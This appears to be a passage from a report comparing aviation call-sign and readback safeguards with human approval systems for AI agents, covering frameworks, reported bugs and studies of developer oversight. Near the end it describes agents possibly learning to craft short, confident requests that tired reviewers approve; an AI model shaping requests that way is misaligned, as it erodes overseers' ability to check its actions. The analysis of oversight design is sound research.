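The models were better at noticing a swapped call sign, such as BAW132 for BAW123, than a missing condition. One readback repeated "climb" and the new altitude but left out the requirement to do so before a certain point. A written approval can lose a condition in the same way. If Ruth types "yes, once the backup has finished" and Agent A answers "deleting orders-stage-0412", the label and the snapshot are right but the timing is wrong.

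Recognising an error also proved different from judging how serious it was. Before extra training, GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus scored 79% and 78% at telling correct readbacks from wrong ones. But GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 46% of all cases, compared with 5% for Qwen-Plus. A team that wants its software to interrupt people only for serious mismatches would have to test both abilities.

In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 1,140 exchanges from Chinese air traffic recordings and made most of the faulty readbacks by altering correct ones. Their system combines a small trained classifier with a language model that is given similar examples. It put 91% of the exchanges in the right one of five classes, such as correct, incorrect or incomplete. Hand-written matching rules scored about 26%, and a language model with a detailed prompt scored 43%. The same model with a simpler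 prompt and no examples scored 48%, the same as labelling every exchange "correct".

In both tests, the program received each clearance already paired with its reply. On a shared channel, software first has to work out which messages belong together, and cross-talk is a mistake in that step. A program could correctly judge that "yes, go ahead" permits a deletion and still attach it to the wrong deletion.

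In *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues used real radio traffic, so their program had to pair clearances with readbacks itself. It transcribes the speech, extracts the call sign and instructions, and keeps a separate record for each call sign. A clearance puts that aircraft's record into a waiting state. The readback then changes the state to correct or wrong. If no readback arrives within a set time, such as 30 seconds, the program marks it as missing.

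The researchers tested the program on 2,200 exchanges from Icelandic airspace, 87 of which contained an error. Six controllers also acted out 76 exchanges, 51 of them with errors. To find the source of the program's mistakes, they replaced its transcripts with accurate human ones, and then also supplied the correct meaning of each message. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

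| Exchanges | What the program received | Errors detected | Alarms that were false | Correct exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Speech | 82% | 67% | 7% |
| Recorded | Accurate transcript | 94% | 58% | 5% |
| Recorded | Transcript and its meaning | 97% | 18% | 1% |
| Acted | Speech | 82% | 13% | 24% |
| Acted | Accurate transcript | 94% | 11% | 24% |
| Acted | Transcript and its meaning | 94% | 0% | 0% |

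Helmke and colleagues define "false alarm rate" as the share of alarms that are wrong, which depends heavily on how common errors are. The program flagged correct exchanges 24% of the time when they were acted, more than three times as often as in the real recordings. But two-thirds of the acted exchanges contained an error, so most alarms were bound to be right, and the false alarm rate was 13%, compared with 67% for the real recordings.

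Cross-talk is rarer than other readback errors, so a checker that looked only for cross-talk would do worse. On the tapes, the wrong aircraft accepted about one message in 2,600. If a checker flagged 7% of correct exchanges and caught 82% of wrong matches, it would raise about 220 false alarms for each wrong match it caught. If it flagged 1% and caught 97%, it would raise about 27. Either way, Ruth would soon learn to dismiss the warnings.

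Chat avoids speech recognition errors, but the table suggests that this alone would help only a little. Even with an accurate transcript, 58% of the alarms on real traffic were false because the program misinterpreted unusual phrasing. Most of the improvement came from giving it the meaning as well. Approval software can come close to this if the request and the answer store the identifier and the exact action in fixed fields, which it can compare without interpreting sentences.

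Even with correct interpretation, the program missed three of the 87 errors. In one, the pilot had clearly given a call sign that no aircraft in the airspace was using. An approval channel should reject a label that matches no pending request, and software can do this with a simple lookup.

Tests with made-up errors can also make a checker seem more accurate than it is. The Icelandic project developed a neural network alongside its rules and trained it on program-generated errors. The network detected 98% of the errors in similar generated examples, 82% of those that the controllers acted out, and 43% of those in the recordings. Part of the drop occurred because about half of the recorded errors were missing readbacks, and the researchers had designed the network to find only incorrect ones. The results of Chang and colleagues and Deng and colleagues also depend largely on constructed errors,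 so they may not apply to live traffic.

These checkers also treat the controller's clearance as correct. When *SCOPE* suggests a corrected readback, it copies the controller's instruction and moves the call sign to the end. If Ruth clicks the button under the wrong request, such a checker will find no mismatch.

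## Aviation countermeasures in service and their results

Automatic readback checkers are recent. For decades, aviation has relied on rules about what pilots and controllers must repeat and check. Airlines have also given their flights more distinct call signs, and controllers now send some clearances as text addressed to a single aircraft. These measures address different causes of cross-talk, and each has introduced new errors.

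### Readback rules

In 1983 Monan found that US rules required neither a readback from the pilot nor a check by the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, now requires both. Pilots must read back routes, altitudes, headings, speeds, runway instructions, the runway in use, the air pressure setting and the code that identifies their aircraft on radar. The controller must listen and correct any discrepancy at once. *Call Sign Confusion Initiative* (2017), a paper by the airlines' trade association, IATA, points out that the pilot and the controller must also both say which aircraft the clearance is for.

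US rules put more of the duty on the controller. The FAA's manual only advises pilots to read back altitudes, headings and runway assignments, but controllers must make sure that any readback they receive is correct, and they must obtain one after telling a crew to stop short of a runway. US regulations also forbid pilots to follow a clearance that a radar controller has issued to another aircraft, but this doesn't prevent the error when a crew believes the clearance is its own.

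It is hard to tell how much these rules have achieved. Pilots on US approach frequencies read back more of what they heard in 2003–2004 than in the 1990s, but controllers still have to listen to the readbacks. EUROCONTROL's *EVAIR Bulletin No 20*, which summarises voluntary incident reports from 2013 to 2017, attributes 23% of pilots' reports of call sign confusion at least partly to air traffic control. Missed hearbacks were the most common factor in that group, at 26%. For 2022, EUROCONTROL's *EVAIR Bulletin No 25* puts missed hearbacks at 9% of the factors behind call sign confusion. The lower figure isn't evidence of improvement, because EUROCONTROL changed its classification in between and the two percentages are shares of different totals.

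A January 2017 report describes a mix-up between two flights of the same airline, whose callsigns were changed to AAA341 and AAA431A to hide their identity. A controller told AAA341 to switch to the next sector's frequency. The crew of AAA431A read the instruction back, the controller didn't notice, and the wrong aircraft switched. Controllers had to use the emergency frequency to reach both crews. An agent that has stopped reading the chat would need a similar second channel for receiving a stop order.

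In another case, from August 2017, a crew acted on a clearance meant for another aircraft even though the controller had done what the rules require. The controller cleared RRR413A to climb to 28,000 feet, but another transmission blocked the readback. The controller repeated the clearance, stressed whom it was for and received a correct readback from the right crew. However, the crew of AAA43A, which had permission to descend to 29,000 feet, had heard an instruction to descend to 28,000. Its first officer read that back, and the aircraft descended to the wrong altitude. Two crews answering at once would explain the blocked transmission. In the snapshot channel, a correct restatement from Agent A likewise wouldn't prove that Agent B hadn't also taken Ruth's yes as meant for it.

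Readbacks also take time on the frequency. Controllers on the Volpe tapes sent about 150 messages an hour. If each message gets a three-second readback, readbacks fill seven and a half minutes of every hour, during which nobody else can transmit without blocking them. Shortening readbacks would free some of that time but would remove the details that reveal a mistake.

### Warnings and temporary names

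US rules require controllers who notice two similar call signs to warn the crews and to stress whatever distinguishes the two names. For example, a controller can address United 31 as "United 31 United" when another airline's flight 31 is on the frequency. The incident reports described earlier do not show whether such warnings prevent errors or are rarely given. A warning can fail when a crew is in a hurry, as in the Archer 678 case.

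Crews can also detect call sign confusion. In December 2017 the pilot of TTT572C called a controller, who answered "TTT752" and gave a direct route. The pilot accepted the route, then asked the controller to confirm it and suggested that the call sign might be wrong. The controller had confused the call signs, and EUROCONTROL credits the crew with detecting this. However, the pilot accepted the clearance before questioning it, which is safe only if there is time to reverse the action.

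ICAO also allows a controller to temporarily give an aircraft a different type of call sign. According to IATA, the controller should, where appropriate, first identify the aircraft by its position or altitude, because its call sign is in doubt. The change applies only in the airspace where confusion is likely. The aircraft returns to its planned call sign when it moves to another control unit, so that the next controller hears the call sign they expect, unless the two units have agreed otherwise.

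Sultana, then chief operating officer of the EUROCONTROL directorate that manages Europe's air traffic network, doubted in 2013 that this was realistic on a busy approach frequency, where controllers barely have time for their normal messages (*Safer Network for less*). Warnings have the same weakness, because controllers need to give them more often as the frequency gets more crowded, but have less time to do so.

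### Call signs with letters

Changing call signs before the flight avoids this problem, but many airlines use the flight number on the ticket as the call sign and can hardly change it after selling tickets. *Call Sign Similarity* (Amar, Lawrence and Vignaux, 2009) describes how an airline can separate the two. Lufthansa flight 3771 can keep its number for passengers and become 377C, 7PC or 53PC on the radio.

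They report that number-only call signs were a factor in 84% of occurrences involving similar or confused call signs, and alphanumeric ones, which mix digits and letters, in 10%. This sounds like strong evidence for letters, but it depends on how many flights used each format. If 89% of flights had number-only call signs, the two formats would be equally risky, because

84 / (84 + 10) = 0.89.

If only half of them did, number-only call signs would be more than eight times as risky. Amar and colleagues don't give the share.

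Letters in call signs also cause problems. On a screen, B resembles 8 and S resembles 5, and EUROCONTROL still lists confusion between 5 and S on pilots' displays among the problems of 2022. Letters are spoken as long words, such as "Lima" for L. Amar and colleagues describe a "last letter phenomenon", in which people reported two call signs as similar when only the final letter matched. They suspect that crews remember the last sound and act on it without recalling the digits before it. People also struggled with formats that switch from digit to letter and back, such as 4R6.

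EUROCONTROL's *Abbreviation and Misinterpretation of 'Type c' Call Signs* (2010) warned of another slip, in which people shortened the call sign Highjet 045K to 45K or misspoke it as 405K. Some crews were then unsure which flight the controller was addressing. The UK CAA's *SERA.14050 Radiotelephony call signs for aircraft* forbids abbreviating a call sign made up of an airline's name and a flight identification. Even so, SKYbrary's *ICAO Aircraft Operator and Radiotelephony Designators* (2022) mentions a growing number of reports of such abbreviation, usually involving call signs that end in two letters. People tend to shorten labels that are awkward to say, and they may drop the part that made the label unique.

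Avoiding easily confused characters reduces the number of available call signs. An airline may use up to four digits, up to three digits and a letter, or one or two digits and two letters. If no call sign starts with zero, the formats with letters allow about 93,000 combinations, or about 50,000 without the eight letters that Amar and colleagues list as easily mistaken for digits. That is still plenty for one airline, but most of these combinations resemble many others, so far fewer can safely be in use together.

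Some countries refused alphanumeric call signs over their territory when Amar and colleagues wrote, so not every airline could switch. ICAO's *Use of Alphanumeric Callsigns to Reduce Callsign Confusion*, a working paper on the Middle East, attributes slow adoption in some states to people not knowing about the problem, not seeing letters as a solution, or not wanting to change how they work. Airlines in the region have nevertheless switched on a large scale. In a presentation included in *Safety Significance and Implementation of Alphanumeric Call Signs* (2022), from CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers, Qatar Airways listed 380 alphanumeric call signs for its summer 2022 schedule.

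### Screening schedules for similar names

Letters in call signs help only if an airline combines them well. EUROCONTROL's Call Sign Similarity Tool checks an airline's schedule before each season. It grew out of a service that France's air traffic control provider had run for more than 15 years, largely by hand, for French airlines and a few others.

Suppose an airline plans flights 1368 and 1386. The tool's rules treat these numbers as a conflict because they have the same digits in a different order. The tool then checks whether the flights will be in the same airspace or at the same airport at the same time, allowing a margin of 10 to 40 minutes. If so, it proposes a new call sign for one of them, and the airline decides whether to accept it.

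According to IATA's paper, the tool had 23 rules in 2017. Some apply to a single call sign. For example, 444 is unsuitable because a crew might drop one of the repeated digits, and 330 because it sounds like an altitude of 33,000 feet. Others apply to pairs of flights that overlap. The recommended rules flag 234 and 534 because they end in the same two digits, and 23L and 257L because they end in the same letter. A few apply to the whole schedule, so that an airline doesn't use one call sign for two flight numbers even if those flights never overlap.

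Hamming distance understates the risk of confusion from swapped digits, as in 1368 and 1386, and can't be calculated for 23L and 257L because their lengths differ. The rules flag both pairs.

But strict rules limit how many call signs an airline can use at once. If no two overlapping flights may have call signs ending in the same two digits, the airline can use at most 100 number-only call signs of two or more digits. If no two may end in the same letter, it can use at most 26 with a single final letter, or 23 after leaving out O, I and S, as the rules advise. A large airline may therefore have to accept some similar call signs and rank the rules by importance, as EUROCONTROL's user group does.

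The rules would have flagged flights 218 and 1018 of the same airline, the pair on the Volpe tapes in which the wrong crew accepted a landing clearance. They would not have flagged flights 283 and 253 of different airlines, because the tool screens one airline's schedule at a time. Amar and colleagues expected screening within airlines to remove 74% of similarities, and expected a later service that also compared airlines with each other to raise this to 80%. They planned that service for winter 2012, but in its bulletin for 2018–2022 EUROCONTROL said it was still collecting evidence for the decision to go ahead.

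India made similar rules compulsory in March 2017, including some that apply between airlines. Two airlines may not use the same flight number within two hours of each other at the same airport or in the same airspace. Under the rules, airlines should also add a D to the number of a delayed flight. The D is useful to controllers, but it can put 236 and 236D in the air on the same day. A later paper on India submitted to ICAO still links similar call signs to wrong readbacks, aircraft on runways without permission and losses of separation. Without rates from before and after 2017, nobody can tell whether the rules failed or kept the problem from getting worse.

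### Airlines with and without the tool

By summer 2013, 15 airlines had used the tool. Sultana reported that they had far fewer similar call signs within their own schedules than other airlines, or none at all, but that EUROCONTROL needed more data to be sure. For 2013–2017, EUROCONTROL found that airlines using the tool had on average two to seven times fewer problems with similar or confused call signs.

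A later bulletin reported the opposite. Over 2018–2022, EUROCONTROL recorded slightly more call sign similarities among airlines that used the tool than among those that didn't. In 2022, confusions between flights of the same airline were also more common among airlines that used it.

Neither result shows whether the tool works, because the number of users kept growing. Suppose 100 airlines of equal size each produce ten reports a year without the tool and four with it. When 20 airlines use it, the users produce 80 reports and the others 800, which makes the tool look ten times better. When 80 airlines use it, the users produce 320 reports and the others 200, so the tool appears to do harm. In both years, it cuts each user's reports by 60%. EUROCONTROL warns that the growing number of users could raise the users' figures, which suggests that it doesn't divide each group's reports by that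 group's flights. If so, the same flaw made the tool look better than it was in the early years, when it had few users.

The reports are also voluntary. EUROCONTROL had campaigned for airlines and controllers to report call sign confusion, and it couldn't tell whether the sharp rise in pilots' reports in 2022 came from better reporting or more confusion. Traffic was also recovering after the pandemic. IATA's worldwide database showed a slight decrease in Europe that year. Airlines that join a safety scheme may also be the ones that report most diligently or had the worst problem to begin with.

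The people who report don't agree on what to count, either. According to the bulletin for 2018–2022, EUROCONTROL and its partners never agreed on a definition for the reports. EUROCONTROL did present its rules as "agreed definitions" of similarity when it published them, according to ATC Network's *EUROCONTROL publishes call sign similarity rules for aircraft operators*. But the tool applies those fixed rules to a schedule, while controllers report whatever sounded similar on the day, so they could still report an airline that had cleared every conflict under the rules.

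A fair comparison needs a measure of how often confusion was possible. Lombardi and Patriarca (2025), in *A set of indicators to assess the impact of call sign similarities*, propose two: how often pairs of similar call signs occur, and how long both flights of a pair are in the same sector. Suppose one airline has four confusions in 200 hours of such overlap and another has two in 50 hours. The second airline has fewer reports but twice the rate, four per 100 hours compared with two. These measures would also show the tool's direct effect, because it can shorten the overlap but can't change how well crews listen. An approval channel could similarly log how long two requests with similar names are pending together.

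Airlines may be reaching the limit of what they can achieve by improving their own call signs separately. In a paper to ICAO, the United Arab Emirates describes call sign confusion as a critical safety issue even after individual airlines adopted alphanumeric call signs, and asks for coordination between airlines. Two airlines that choose sensible call signs independently can still choose the same ones, much as two agents can both number their requests from 1.

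### Text messages addressed to one aircraft

In controller–pilot data link communications (CPDLC), the controller and the crew exchange text messages over a connection to one aircraft. Other crews don't receive these messages, so they can't overhear a clearance meant for another aircraft and accept it. To set up the connection, the crew logs on with flight details, which the ground system compares with the flight plan.

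Each message carries an identification number. A reply also carries a reference number, which repeats the identification number of the message it answers. In the following example, a crew asks to climb and receives permission.

| Message | Identification number | Reference number |
|---|---|---|
| The crew asks to climb to 37,000 feet | 8 | None |
| The controller clears the climb | 13 | 8 |
| The crew accepts | 9 | 13 |

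The software fills in the numbers, so nobody has to type or remember them. They run from 0 to 63 and then start again, with a separate count for each connection. A number therefore identifies a message only within its connection, and only while few messages are open.

Crews answer a clearance with fixed replies. WILCO means they will comply and UNABLE means they can't, and either one closes the exchange. STANDBY keeps it open while they decide. ROGER is for messages that only give information, so crews can't use it to accept a climb. A single reply covers the whole message. If the controller combines two instructions and the crew can follow only one, they have to answer UNABLE to both, and the controller sends a new message. Ruth would likewise need to be able to reject Agent A's whole request and get a new one if it asked to delete seven snapshots and she objected to one.

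A WILCO reply identifies exactly which message it answers but doesn't repeat the content, and crews don't normally have to read a text clearance back by voice. Written text prevents mishearing, but a crew that misreads the clearance sends the controller the same WILCO as a crew that understood it.

Blajev (2025), in *NM Top 5 Safety Priorities*, analysed 291 of the most serious European incidents of 2024 for EUROCONTROL. In two of them, crews misinterpreted a "Cleared to via" message, which clears an aircraft to a point by a particular route, and infringed restricted airspace. A crew could make this mistake by overlooking the route and flying straight to the point. If the clearance had been given by radio, a readback that left out the route would have given the controller a chance to notice the error.

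A message can also arrive late. Suppose a controller sends a climb clearance, hears nothing and gives the altitude to another aircraft. If the clearance appears ten minutes later, its message numbers will be in order, and a crew that obeys it will climb into the other aircraft's path. Messages therefore carry the time they were sent, and the receiving aircraft's equipment compares it with the aircraft's own clock, though some older equipment lacks this check. If the delay exceeds a set limit, the equipment rejects the message or marks it as late, and the crew should check with the controller by voice before acting.

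The time limit catches messages that arrive late, but not clearances the controller no longer wants followed. If a controller changes their mind 20 seconds after sending a clearance, the message is still recent enough to pass. The controller then has to tell the crew by voice to disregard it, which brings back the risks of the shared frequency. The limit also doesn't help if a crew receives a message promptly but leaves it on the screen while busy. The ground system can alert the controller when a reply is overdue, but it can't recall the message.

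Addressing also doesn't prevent a controller from choosing the wrong aircraft. If the controller selects flight 1386 on the display instead of 1368, the clearance goes to 1386, its crew answers WILCO, and every number matches. On the radio, the crew of 1368 might have noticed that a clearance it had requested went to another flight, but with text it sees only that its own request is still open. Ruth can make the same mistake by clicking the button under the wrong request, although Daniel can still see her click in the shared channel.

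CPDLC was a factor in 6 of the 97 en route incidents in Blajev's sample. Two were the misread routes, and the other four began when a controller overlooked a nearby aircraft while clearing another. Blajev's account of the six mentions no misdirected or late messages. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample contains only serious incidents, so it would leave out cases that somebody corrected in time. The sample also can't show whether text is safer than voice without the number of clearances controllers sent by each.

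Overlooking a nearby aircraft was by far the most common cause in the en route sample, behind 50 of the 97 incidents. In 17 of the 50, the controller had just granted a pilot's request to climb or descend. Matching every answer to the right request would not prevent this kind of error, because the clearance itself conflicts with another aircraft. Ruth could make the same mistake if she approved Agent A's request while Agent C was still copying records out of the snapshot, even if Agent A knew the approval was for its request.

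## Approval systems for AI agents and studies of the people who use them

Most approval software for agents, like the text link between controllers and aircraft, has the computer keep track of the number that links an answer to its request. The designs differ in what that number refers to and in how they handle an answer without one.

### How an agent pauses and resumes

To delete a snapshot, a language model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names an operation and its details, and the surrounding program carries the operation out. Approval software holds the call until a person decides. In the sequence from Ably described earlier, the program suspends the agent's run, meaning its current stretch of work, and every connected device shows the request. The person's answer carries the identifiers of the original message, the tool call and the run. The program then restarts the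 agent under the same run, and the agent reads the answer from the channel's history.

No copy of the agent has to keep running while Ruth decides. OpenAI's agent toolkit also pauses a run until someone approves or rejects the call, and an example from OpenAI saves the paused run to a file that a different process can load later. AG-UI's *Interrupts* describes a protocol for connecting agents to user interfaces in which the run ends at the pause, and a new run begins with a response to each open request. In all these designs, the program that acts on an answer may not be the one that sent the request, so it needs the saved record to match the answer to the request.

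The label determines how precisely a decision is connected to an action. Ably's label identifies one tool call, but the coding-agent example in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* uses a coarser one. There, an approval names only the execution, which is one run of a program that the model has written, while a rejection also carries a sequence number. Suppose the program pauses before deleting a snapshot, and Ruth and Daniel both click "approve". Ruth's click releases the deletion, and the program continues until it pauses before a second deletion. Daniel's click then arrives with the same execution label. Unless the software checks something else, his click releases the second deletion, which he has never seen.

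### Four designs compared

Ably's design is built around a shared channel, while LangGraph, from the company LangChain, is a general framework in which developers lay out an agent's work as a graph of steps. A step can pause with a question for a person, and the software saves the task's state and waits indefinitely. Each question has an identifier. LangChain's *LangGraph v0.4* announced that one reply could answer several questions, with each answer listed under its question's identifier.

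Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks for permission in the terminal window where it is running. Anthropic's *Channels reference* explains how to send the same question to a chat app. The message includes a five-letter label, and the person replies "yes" or "no" followed by the label. The labels never use the letter l, which people could mistake for a 1 or a capital I. The other 25 letters give

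25⁵ = 9,765,625

labels. If the software picks them at random, the chance that any two of ten pending requests share a label is about 1 in 217,000.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, takes approvals in Slack, Discord, Telegram and other chat programs. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, people can click a button in some of these programs or type a command with the request's identifier and a decision. They can allow the action once, allow it always or deny it. Matching an approval to the wrong request is more harmful when the decision is "always", because the mistaken permission also covers later actions.

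The table compares what the four guides specify. A dash means that the guide gives no rule.

| Situation | Ably | LangGraph (LangChain) | Claude Code (Anthropic) | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several pending requests | Each answer names one tool call | Answers carry identifiers, but within a step their order decides | Each answer names a five-letter label | Each answer names an identifier |
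| Two different answers | Screens show the later one, but the agent receives both | — | The first one counts | — |
| A typed "yes" | Not an approval, which needs a structured message | Counts if the developer's program passes it on | Reaches the agent as ordinary chat | Not an approval, which needs the command and an identifier |
| Restart | The request stays in the channel's history | The saved state survives, and the step runs again from its beginning | — | — |
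| Edited request | — | Needs a new job if an outside system handles approvals | — | The approval covers only the exact command, folder and environment |

### Answers matched by position

LangGraph sometimes matches decisions to actions by order instead of by identifier. When an agent asks for several actions together, the default mode of LangGraph's ready-made approval component expects the decisions in the same order as the actions, according to LangChain. In a GitHub description of the component's redesign, sydney-runkle (2025) explained that the answers carry no identifiers so that developers can use the same format for other kinds of question.

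This works as long as nothing changes the order. Suppose Agent A asks to delete orders-stage-0412 and then orders-prod-0412, but Ruth's screen sorts the list alphabetically and puts production first. She rejects the production deletion and approves the staging one. If the screen sends her decisions in the order she saw the requests, the software keeps the staging snapshot and deletes the production one.

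Answers can also go to the wrong questions within a single step. LangGraph resumes a paused step by rerunning it from the beginning and assigning the saved answers to questions in the order it reaches them. If the rerun skips a question, the next one gets the skipped question's answer, so LangChain warns developers never to skip questions.

For example, a step might ask for approval to delete a staging snapshot and then a production snapshot, skipping any that no longer exists. Ruth approves the first request, but a colleague deletes the staging snapshot by hand before the step restarts. On the second run, the step skips the staging question and applies Ruth's answer to the production question, which is now first. This approves the production deletion, although Ruth made no mistake and approved only the staging deletion.

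Restarting a step can also repeat a request. If the step posts its question to Slack and then pauses, the second run will post the question again, even though Ruth has already answered it. The channel then shows a request that nobody is waiting on. If she answers it with a bare "yes", another agent could mistake her reply for an answer to its own request.

Ably's sample code has a different weakness. It searches the conversation for pending bank transfers and displays the first one it finds in a dialog box. If two are pending, the second can appear in the same place after Ruth approves the first, so an accidental double click could approve both. A developer can easily change this, but people often copy sample code unchanged.

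### Typed answers and competing answers

Claude Code's chat relay uses ordinary code, not the language model, to check whether a typed reply consists of "yes" or "no" and a label of five permitted letters. If it does, the code sends the decision to Claude Code, which applies it only if the label belongs to an open request. Ruth's "yes, go ahead" would fail the format check, so it would go to the agent as an ordinary chat message and the permission request would stay open.

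That protects the pending action, but a stray message that arrives while the agent is busy still waits for the agent's next turn. By then, someone else may have settled the permission request, and the agent may have asked an unrelated question in the chat, so "yes, go ahead" would look like a reply to that question.

A reply can also be lost. If Ruth types "yes today", the code takes "today" for a label, because it has five letters and no letter l. Claude Code finds no request with that label and drops the answer without telling anyone. Gumloop, another maker of agent software, returns an error when an answer's identifier is unknown, repeated or already resolved. Displaying an error takes more work, but the sender then knows the answer didn't count.

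Other designs accept free text. By default, DataRobot's software resumes a paused agent with the user's next message, whatever it contains. This is convenient when one person is talking to one agent, but in the snapshot channel, Daniel's next remark could be taken as the answer to a question meant for Ruth. Korovin proposed that any message to a bot in a shared Slack thread, from anyone, should close the pending request without approving it. A chance remark could not then approve a deletion, but it could cancel one that Ruth was still checking.

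LangGraph leaves the choice to the developer, who can pass almost any value back to the waiting step. In Python, which many developers use with LangGraph, any non-empty text counts as true, so if the program checks only whether the answer is true, the word "no" will approve the action. Newer versions let developers specify the form an answer must take, and can reject anything else.

When two people give different answers, Claude Code applies whichever arrives first and closes the request everywhere. With Ably, every device shows the last answer, but both answers wake the agent. If Ruth approves a deletion and Daniel rejects it a moment later, every screen will show a rejection, but the agent may already have started deleting. Ably tells developers to add their own protection against this. Neither rule favours the more careful reviewer. In Claude Code, for example, a quick approval can take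 effect before someone who is still considering the request rejects it. Cloudflare's example for sensitive operations instead waits for a set number of approvals and refuses a second one from the same person.

### Waiting, restarting and changing the request

Long waits give late answers more chances to cause trouble. Requests in Ably stay pending forever unless the developer adds a time limit. Cloudflare's workflows can wait for months, though its example stops after seven days. OpenClaw's requests expire after 30 minutes by default, and the agent treats the lack of an answer as a refusal. Without an expiry, a channel that receives one request a minute would gain about 14 permanently open requests a day if people overlooked 1% of them, and a stray answer could match any of these.

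A correct answer may also arrive after circumstances have changed. LangChain advises developers to recheck prices, stock levels or policies after a long pause, before the agent changes anything. When an outside system handles approvals, LangChain recommends treating the answer that wakes the agent only as a sign that a person has returned. The agent then looks up the decision under the job's identifier. A misdirected "yes" could still wake the wrong agent, but that agent would find its job unapproved and go back to waiting.

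OpenClaw has the strictest checks for edits made after approval. For commands that run a program or script, it ties the approval to the exact command, the folder and the surrounding settings. Where it can, it also ties the approval to the contents of the one file that will run. If it can't identify a single file, it refuses to run the command, because it couldn't verify that Ruth had approved the code being run. Suppose she approves a clean-up script and Agent A then edits it to delete seven snapshots instead of one. The script's name would stay the same, but its contents would no longer match the approved file.

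### Faults that users and developers have reported

Public reports show that these mechanisms can fail. The clearest is *interrupt() calls in parallel tools generate identical IDs, making multi-interrupt resume impossible*, by the LangGraph user AbhinaavRamesh. In a test program, a simulated agent called tools to draw a circle, a square and a triangle at the same time, and each tool paused for approval. LangGraph recorded three requests but gave them all the same identifier. When the program listed the answers by identifier, each one overwrote the last, so only one remained. One tool could continue, and the other two were stuck with no error message.

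AbhinaavRamesh traced the fault to how LangGraph calculated the identifier. It used only the name of the place in the graph where the tools were running, which was the same for all three requests. LangGraph counted the requests within that place but left the count out of the calculation, and the suggested fix was to include it. A longer identifier would not have helped, because all three were calculated from the same input.

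Every answer in the test was an approval, so it didn't matter which one survived. If a person had rejected the circle and the square and approved the triangle, only the approval would have remained, stored under a label that matched all three requests. The report doesn't show this happening, and a maintainer had not yet confirmed the fault, but readers can easily check the collision using the test program and its output.

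The release notes attached to *fix(exec): add approval race changelog and regressions* describe two related fixes to OpenClaw. The first makes OpenClaw register a request's identifier before announcing the request as pending. Previously, it could announce the request before registration had finished, so a person who answered at once might send an approval that matched nothing. The second fix ties each approval to one named machine, blocks its reuse on another, and adds the machine's name to the prompt so that the person approving the command can see which computer would run it.

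When agents start other agents, a request can appear in more places. Omry's *Sub-agent approval buttons shown in 3 places* described a fault in Cursor, a program for writing code with AI. When one agent started another and the second needed permission, Cursor displayed the same "Allow" button in the conversation, in the status line and in a pop-up window. After Omry approved the request in the conversation, the status line kept showing the button for a long time. The pop-up sometimes didn't show the command. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug. Anyone who clicked "Allow" in a pop-up with no command would have sent an answer with a valid label for a command they couldn't see.

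Duplicate questions can also appear where nobody can answer them. ConnectOnion, which makes agent software, found this when one agent handed work to another that had its own approval screen. The developers concluded that keeping every layer of approval can be as wrong as removing one.

The report that looks most like an approval leading to the wrong action is *Duo Agent gets into a loop creating commits and failing*, from a user of GitLab's Duo agent. The user asked Duo to update a configuration file and approved a commit, which saves a set of changes to a project. Duo took other actions instead and then asked for approval again. The user listed two sessions and included a screenshot from October 2025. The approval may have been matched to the wrong request, or Duo may have received it correctly and then changed its plan, and the user couldn't tell which from the screen.

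None of these reports describes an agent in a shared channel carrying out an action that a person had approved for a different agent. Such errors may not be rare, because issue trackers have the same gaps as voluntary incident reports. Nobody appears to have published a measured rate of misdirected approvals.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed research and technical specifications published up to the end of August 2026. They found stronger evidence that agents could operate more kinds of software and equipment than evidence that the systems around them reliably handled authorisation, recovery and checking. They also warn that a button that lets a person intervene does not prove that the person is in control.

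### How developers say they oversee agents

An approval system that works perfectly can still depend on a person who isn't reading the requests. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents at work at least once a week, 12 of them daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

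The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits on an agent before giving it a task, planning the task with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. This order partly reflects the interview, which asked what people did before, during and after a task. The developers rarely watched agents during the task, when most approval requests appear. Most looked at an agent's reasoning only when something prompted them to, and they mostly skimmed it.

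Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this is because the developers split their work into tasks that an agent could finish quickly, which made it easier to wait for the result. Some also found it hard to correct an agent halfway through. One said that redirecting it didn't work and that the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start over.

For the final review, participants used four shortcuts:

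- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything that looked out of place.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

Not everyone took these shortcuts all the time. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, because colleagues would expect an explanation of how it worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes. The shortcuts helped people cope with more material than they could read, and the researchers regard them as necessary adaptations rather than laziness.

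Two of the shortcuts would be especially risky in the snapshot channel. Someone who has read Agent A's plan to clean up staging will expect its next request to be about staging. Someone who skims the requests will see "orders", "0412" and "delete" in both, and may miss the one word that differs.

The study's seventeen participants are a reasonable number for finding out what kinds of behaviour exist, but too few to show how common any of these habits are. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, because developers at other firms were reluctant to discuss confidential work. The researchers relied on what participants said and did not watch them approve requests or count their mistakes. They recommend clearer settings, help with dividing up tasks, and review screens that show the purpose of each change, but they did not test whether these improve oversight.

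### Approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly stop to ask for permission. Because most requests are routine, people learn to approve them quickly and stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. They also practise the underlying work less, so they lose the skill they need to recognise a bad request. The argument builds on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare moments when they must take over.

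The paper also describes a feedback loop that can arise when developers train or evaluate agents on users' approvals. A tired reviewer's yes counts as a success, so agents may learn to produce short, confident requests that are easy to approve, which makes careful review even less likely. Cross-talk would make such data worse, because a misdirected yes would be recorded as approval of an action nobody had approved.

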